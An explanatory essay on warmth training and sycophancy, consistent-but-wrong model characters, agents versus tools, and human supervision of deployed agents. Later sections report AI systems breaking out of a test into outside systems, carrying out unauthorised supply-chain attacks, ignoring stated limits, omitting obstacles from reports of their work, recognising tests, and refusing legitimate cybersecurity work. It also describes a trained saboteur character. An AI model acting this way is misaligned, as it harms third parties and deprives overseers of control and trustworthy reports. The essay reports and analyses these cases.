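A character that a developer chose deliberately can still do harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what happens when a developer makes a model friendlier. They collected 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models of different sizes, on the rewritten replies.

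The warmer models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions.

| Subject of the questions | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common false beliefs | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General facts | 4.9 points |

The original models were wrong 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

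Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, brief and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning itself therefore did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, but differences in length explained very little of the effect.

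The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who relied on these tests would probably not have noticed the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. People tell white lies to friends, and a model that learns to sound like a friend may learn to do the same. Earlier training may also have linked kindness with inaccuracy, if the people who rated answers preferred kind ones to accurate ones. Developers might avoid this conflict by rewarding both traits together, or by using examples from skilled therapists, who can disagree with someone without being unkind. Nobody has yet shown how well that would work. Commercial models may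 also already be trained more carefully than the five in the study.

### A steady character with wrong answers

Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether the warm models made the same mistakes on every attempt. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows more directly that a character can be consistent and wrong. Researchers had six models play patients from published cases and fill in a standard questionnaire about eating disorders 50 times, each in a separate conversation. For five of the six models, the scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 per cent of their average. In 30 per cent of cases, a model gave the same answer to a question all 50 times.

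But the simulated patients tended to score as more ill than the real ones. When models played healthy people, their scores were close to the bottom of the scale, as they should have been, so the models weren't just giving high answers to everything.

Hägele and colleagues measured erratic errors as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. If a real patient scored 3 and a model playing her averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the squared bias would be 1 and the variance 0.0144. Inconsistency would then account for only about 1.4 per cent of the error, so making the model's character even steadier would hardly improve its answers.

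The same is true of values. Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters, including a saboteur that hid harmful suggestions in apparently helpful advice. Their method is meant to make a character hard to dislodge, which is an advantage when the character is a caring assistant but a serious problem when it is a saboteur.

People can sometimes correct for consistent errors. If a simulated patient always scored a point too high, a researcher could subtract the point. A warm model's errors are harder to correct for because they depend on what the user believes and how the user feels. The model is least accurate with someone who is both unhappy and mistaken, and that person may be the least likely to check the answer.

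## Are narrow, reliable machines the likely outcome?

Intelligent machines probably won't be narrow, if "narrow" means limited in skill. The leading AI products of late 2026 are general models, but companies often restrict what those models may do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that most of the systems they surveyed took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

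There are three possible outcomes. Narrow minds can do only one kind of task. General minds in narrow roles could do much more than their owners let them, like a surgeon employed only to remove moles. General minds with wide discretion choose their own steps and act without asking permission. The argument for focused machines predicts narrow minds, although a general mind in a narrow role might be dependable for some of the same reasons.

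### The case that agents will displace tools

Karnofsky hoped that developers would build tools, which give advice and leave the action to the user. Gwern replied in 2016 that competition would push developers towards agents, because having a person approve every action is slow. One of his examples is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, a limit that a rival firm can escape by removing the supervisor.

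The human supervisor may also stop being useful. In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can seek out the experience it needs. The Go program AlphaGo began by predicting moves from human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games had never reached. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always do a tool's job by giving advice and taking no other action. However, the proof assumes that the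 agent has learned when not to act, and OpenAI had trouble with this in 2026.

These arguments are about how much discretion a machine has, not how broad its skills are. A trading program is an agent with one narrow job, while a chatbot that can discuss anything but cannot act is a general tool. Gwern could be right about agents even if most of them are narrow. He also accepts that regulation, and fear of rare disasters or of many machines failing together, could slow or stop the adoption of agents. He notes that Drexler, who proposed many bounded services in place of one agent, expects the narrower systems to win economically.

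### Why one model does many jobs

A separate economic argument favours general skills. Suppose a company wants to automate 40 office jobs. It could train 40 specialised models, or write 40 sets of instructions for one general model. When a better general model comes out, the company can try its old instructions on it, but it would have to retrain the specialised models to benefit.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly. Fourteen of the 20 used models without further training. They said that fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. The most powerful models also cost little to run compared with the wages of the doctors and engineers they assisted.

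Instructions written for one model do not always work well with another. Some teams kept an old model running alongside its replacement because the new one broke procedures they had built around the old one's behavior. A more capable model can therefore make a system less reliable, at least until somebody adjusts the instructions.

A general model may also need fewer custom connections to other software. Franzen (2026) explains in *Welcome to the AGI era* that OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. If it works as OpenAI intends, developers will no longer need to build a custom connection to each program.

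### General models in narrow roles

Pan and colleagues collected their evidence between April and November 2025. Besides the 20 interviews, they surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on 86 systems that were in use or on trial. In 68 per cent of the systems for which they had an answer, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 per cent it took fewer than five.

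People had fixed the order of the work in advance in 16 of the 20 interview cases. One system helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but cannot change their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated copy of the software, with strict checks before any change went live.

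Other teams limited what an agent could do. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the running system. About half of the surveyed systems served their company's own employees, who could catch mistakes before they reached a customer.

Gwern's point about slow humans matters less in this kind of work than in trading. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and teams said that such agents were still about ten times as fast as people. If an agent takes 30 minutes to do a job that takes a person five hours, and someone spends another 10 minutes checking the result, the job is still done 7.5 times as fast. Many companies would accept that loss of speed to avoid a serious mistake.

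The builders seem to have imposed these limits mainly because they doubted the agents' performance. When Pan and colleagues asked about priorities, 38 per cent of respondents put technical performance first, which included reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Only 17 per cent put compliance with rules first.

It is less clear whether the limits will last. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to gaps in what models can do, which implies that companies will relax the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues think that human supervision may remain as a deliberate design choice. The survey cannot settle the matter because it covered only one period, which ended before the release of models that METR estimates have time horizons of 12 hours or more.

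The sample is also biased towards caution or success, to a degree that is hard to measure. Many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the main results left out failed projects. Pan and colleagues offer their findings as evidence of how teams work, rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Where specialised systems persist

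Specialised models are often still used as parts of a larger system. Some of the interviewed teams paired a general model with a chemistry or text-to-speech model. Another team fine-tuned an openly available model to maintain computer infrastructure, because a commercial model would have been too expensive for the volume of work. Speed can matter too. Three of the four teams with a strict limit on response time had trained their models further.

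Cost favours small models more clearly than narrow ones. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, as 8 dollars per million input tokens (pieces of text) and 40 dollars per million output tokens. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol costs 2 and 10 dollars. If both models used the same amount of text, a company that sent 80 per cent of its work to Sol would pay 40 per cent of the price of using Astra for everything. But Sol is also a general model, so the company would save money without using a narrow one.

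Narrow machines are more likely where a job is clearly defined and people can check the results. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and laboratories can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured. Medical regulation also favors narrow machines, because the maker of a device usually has to state its intended use and provide evidence for that use. A company can test a program that looks for strokes on brain scans against thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but it could never test a general assistant on everything a doctor might ask.

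AI companies also sell specialised versions of their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a life sciences model available only to users the company trusts. The addendum covers medicinal chemistry and genomics, but also cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI evidently does not assume that a specialised model lacks other dangerous skills.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

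On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

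These faults may be connected to OpenAI's success in reducing what it calls "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues more generally that training AIs to be effective tends to make them more driven. If so, Gwern's proof is less useful in practice, because training a model to be a good agent can also make it worse at stopping when it should.

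Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already given conflicting results about whether it would stay within its authorised scope. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

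The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found the opposite ranking in a different experiment. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra carried on after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Still, a perfect score on one test of staying within scope did not guarantee a good score on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

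OpenAI's decision shows that unreliability can stop the release of a more capable model, even when competition is fierce. But the decision delayed the flagship line by only about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models without internet access. OpenAI also released at least one 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which is covered in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October.

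The new flagship is still a general agent, and one old complaint remains. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both 6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That is a serious fault in a model that works alone for hours, because its report may be all the user reads.

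According to Infobae, OpenAI responded by building a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. It also made the models refuse more cybersecurity requests, and admits that this makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for some legitimate work. For safety, OpenAI restricted the role of a general model instead of trying to build a narrow one.

### What could shift the balance

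Whether companies keep a person in charge depends largely on how often the machine fails, how much harm a failure does and how much supervision costs. Suppose checking a task costs 5 dollars and catches 90 per cent of mistakes, and each mistake costs the company 1,000 dollars. Each check then saves, on average, 900 dollars times the failure rate, so checking is worthwhile if the machine fails on more than about 0.56 per cent of tasks. The company would save money by checking a machine that fails on 2 per cent of its tasks, but lose money by checking one that fails on 0.3 per cent.

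Liability rules could reverse that choice. If a new law made the company pay 10,000 dollars for each mistake, checking would be worthwhile at any failure rate above about 0.056 per cent, and the better machine would need a supervisor again. Such a law would favour general minds in narrow roles, while a rule requiring makers to test everything a machine can do would favour narrow minds.

Cheaper supervision could lead a company to supervise more tasks, or to use automatic monitors to give its agents more freedom. Monitors still have to trigger a response in time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, supposedly offline, reached a public chatbot during training. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

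Companies also need to know how often a machine fails in real use before they can safely give it more discretion. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better in tests than at work, a company that relies on the test results may stop supervising it too soon.
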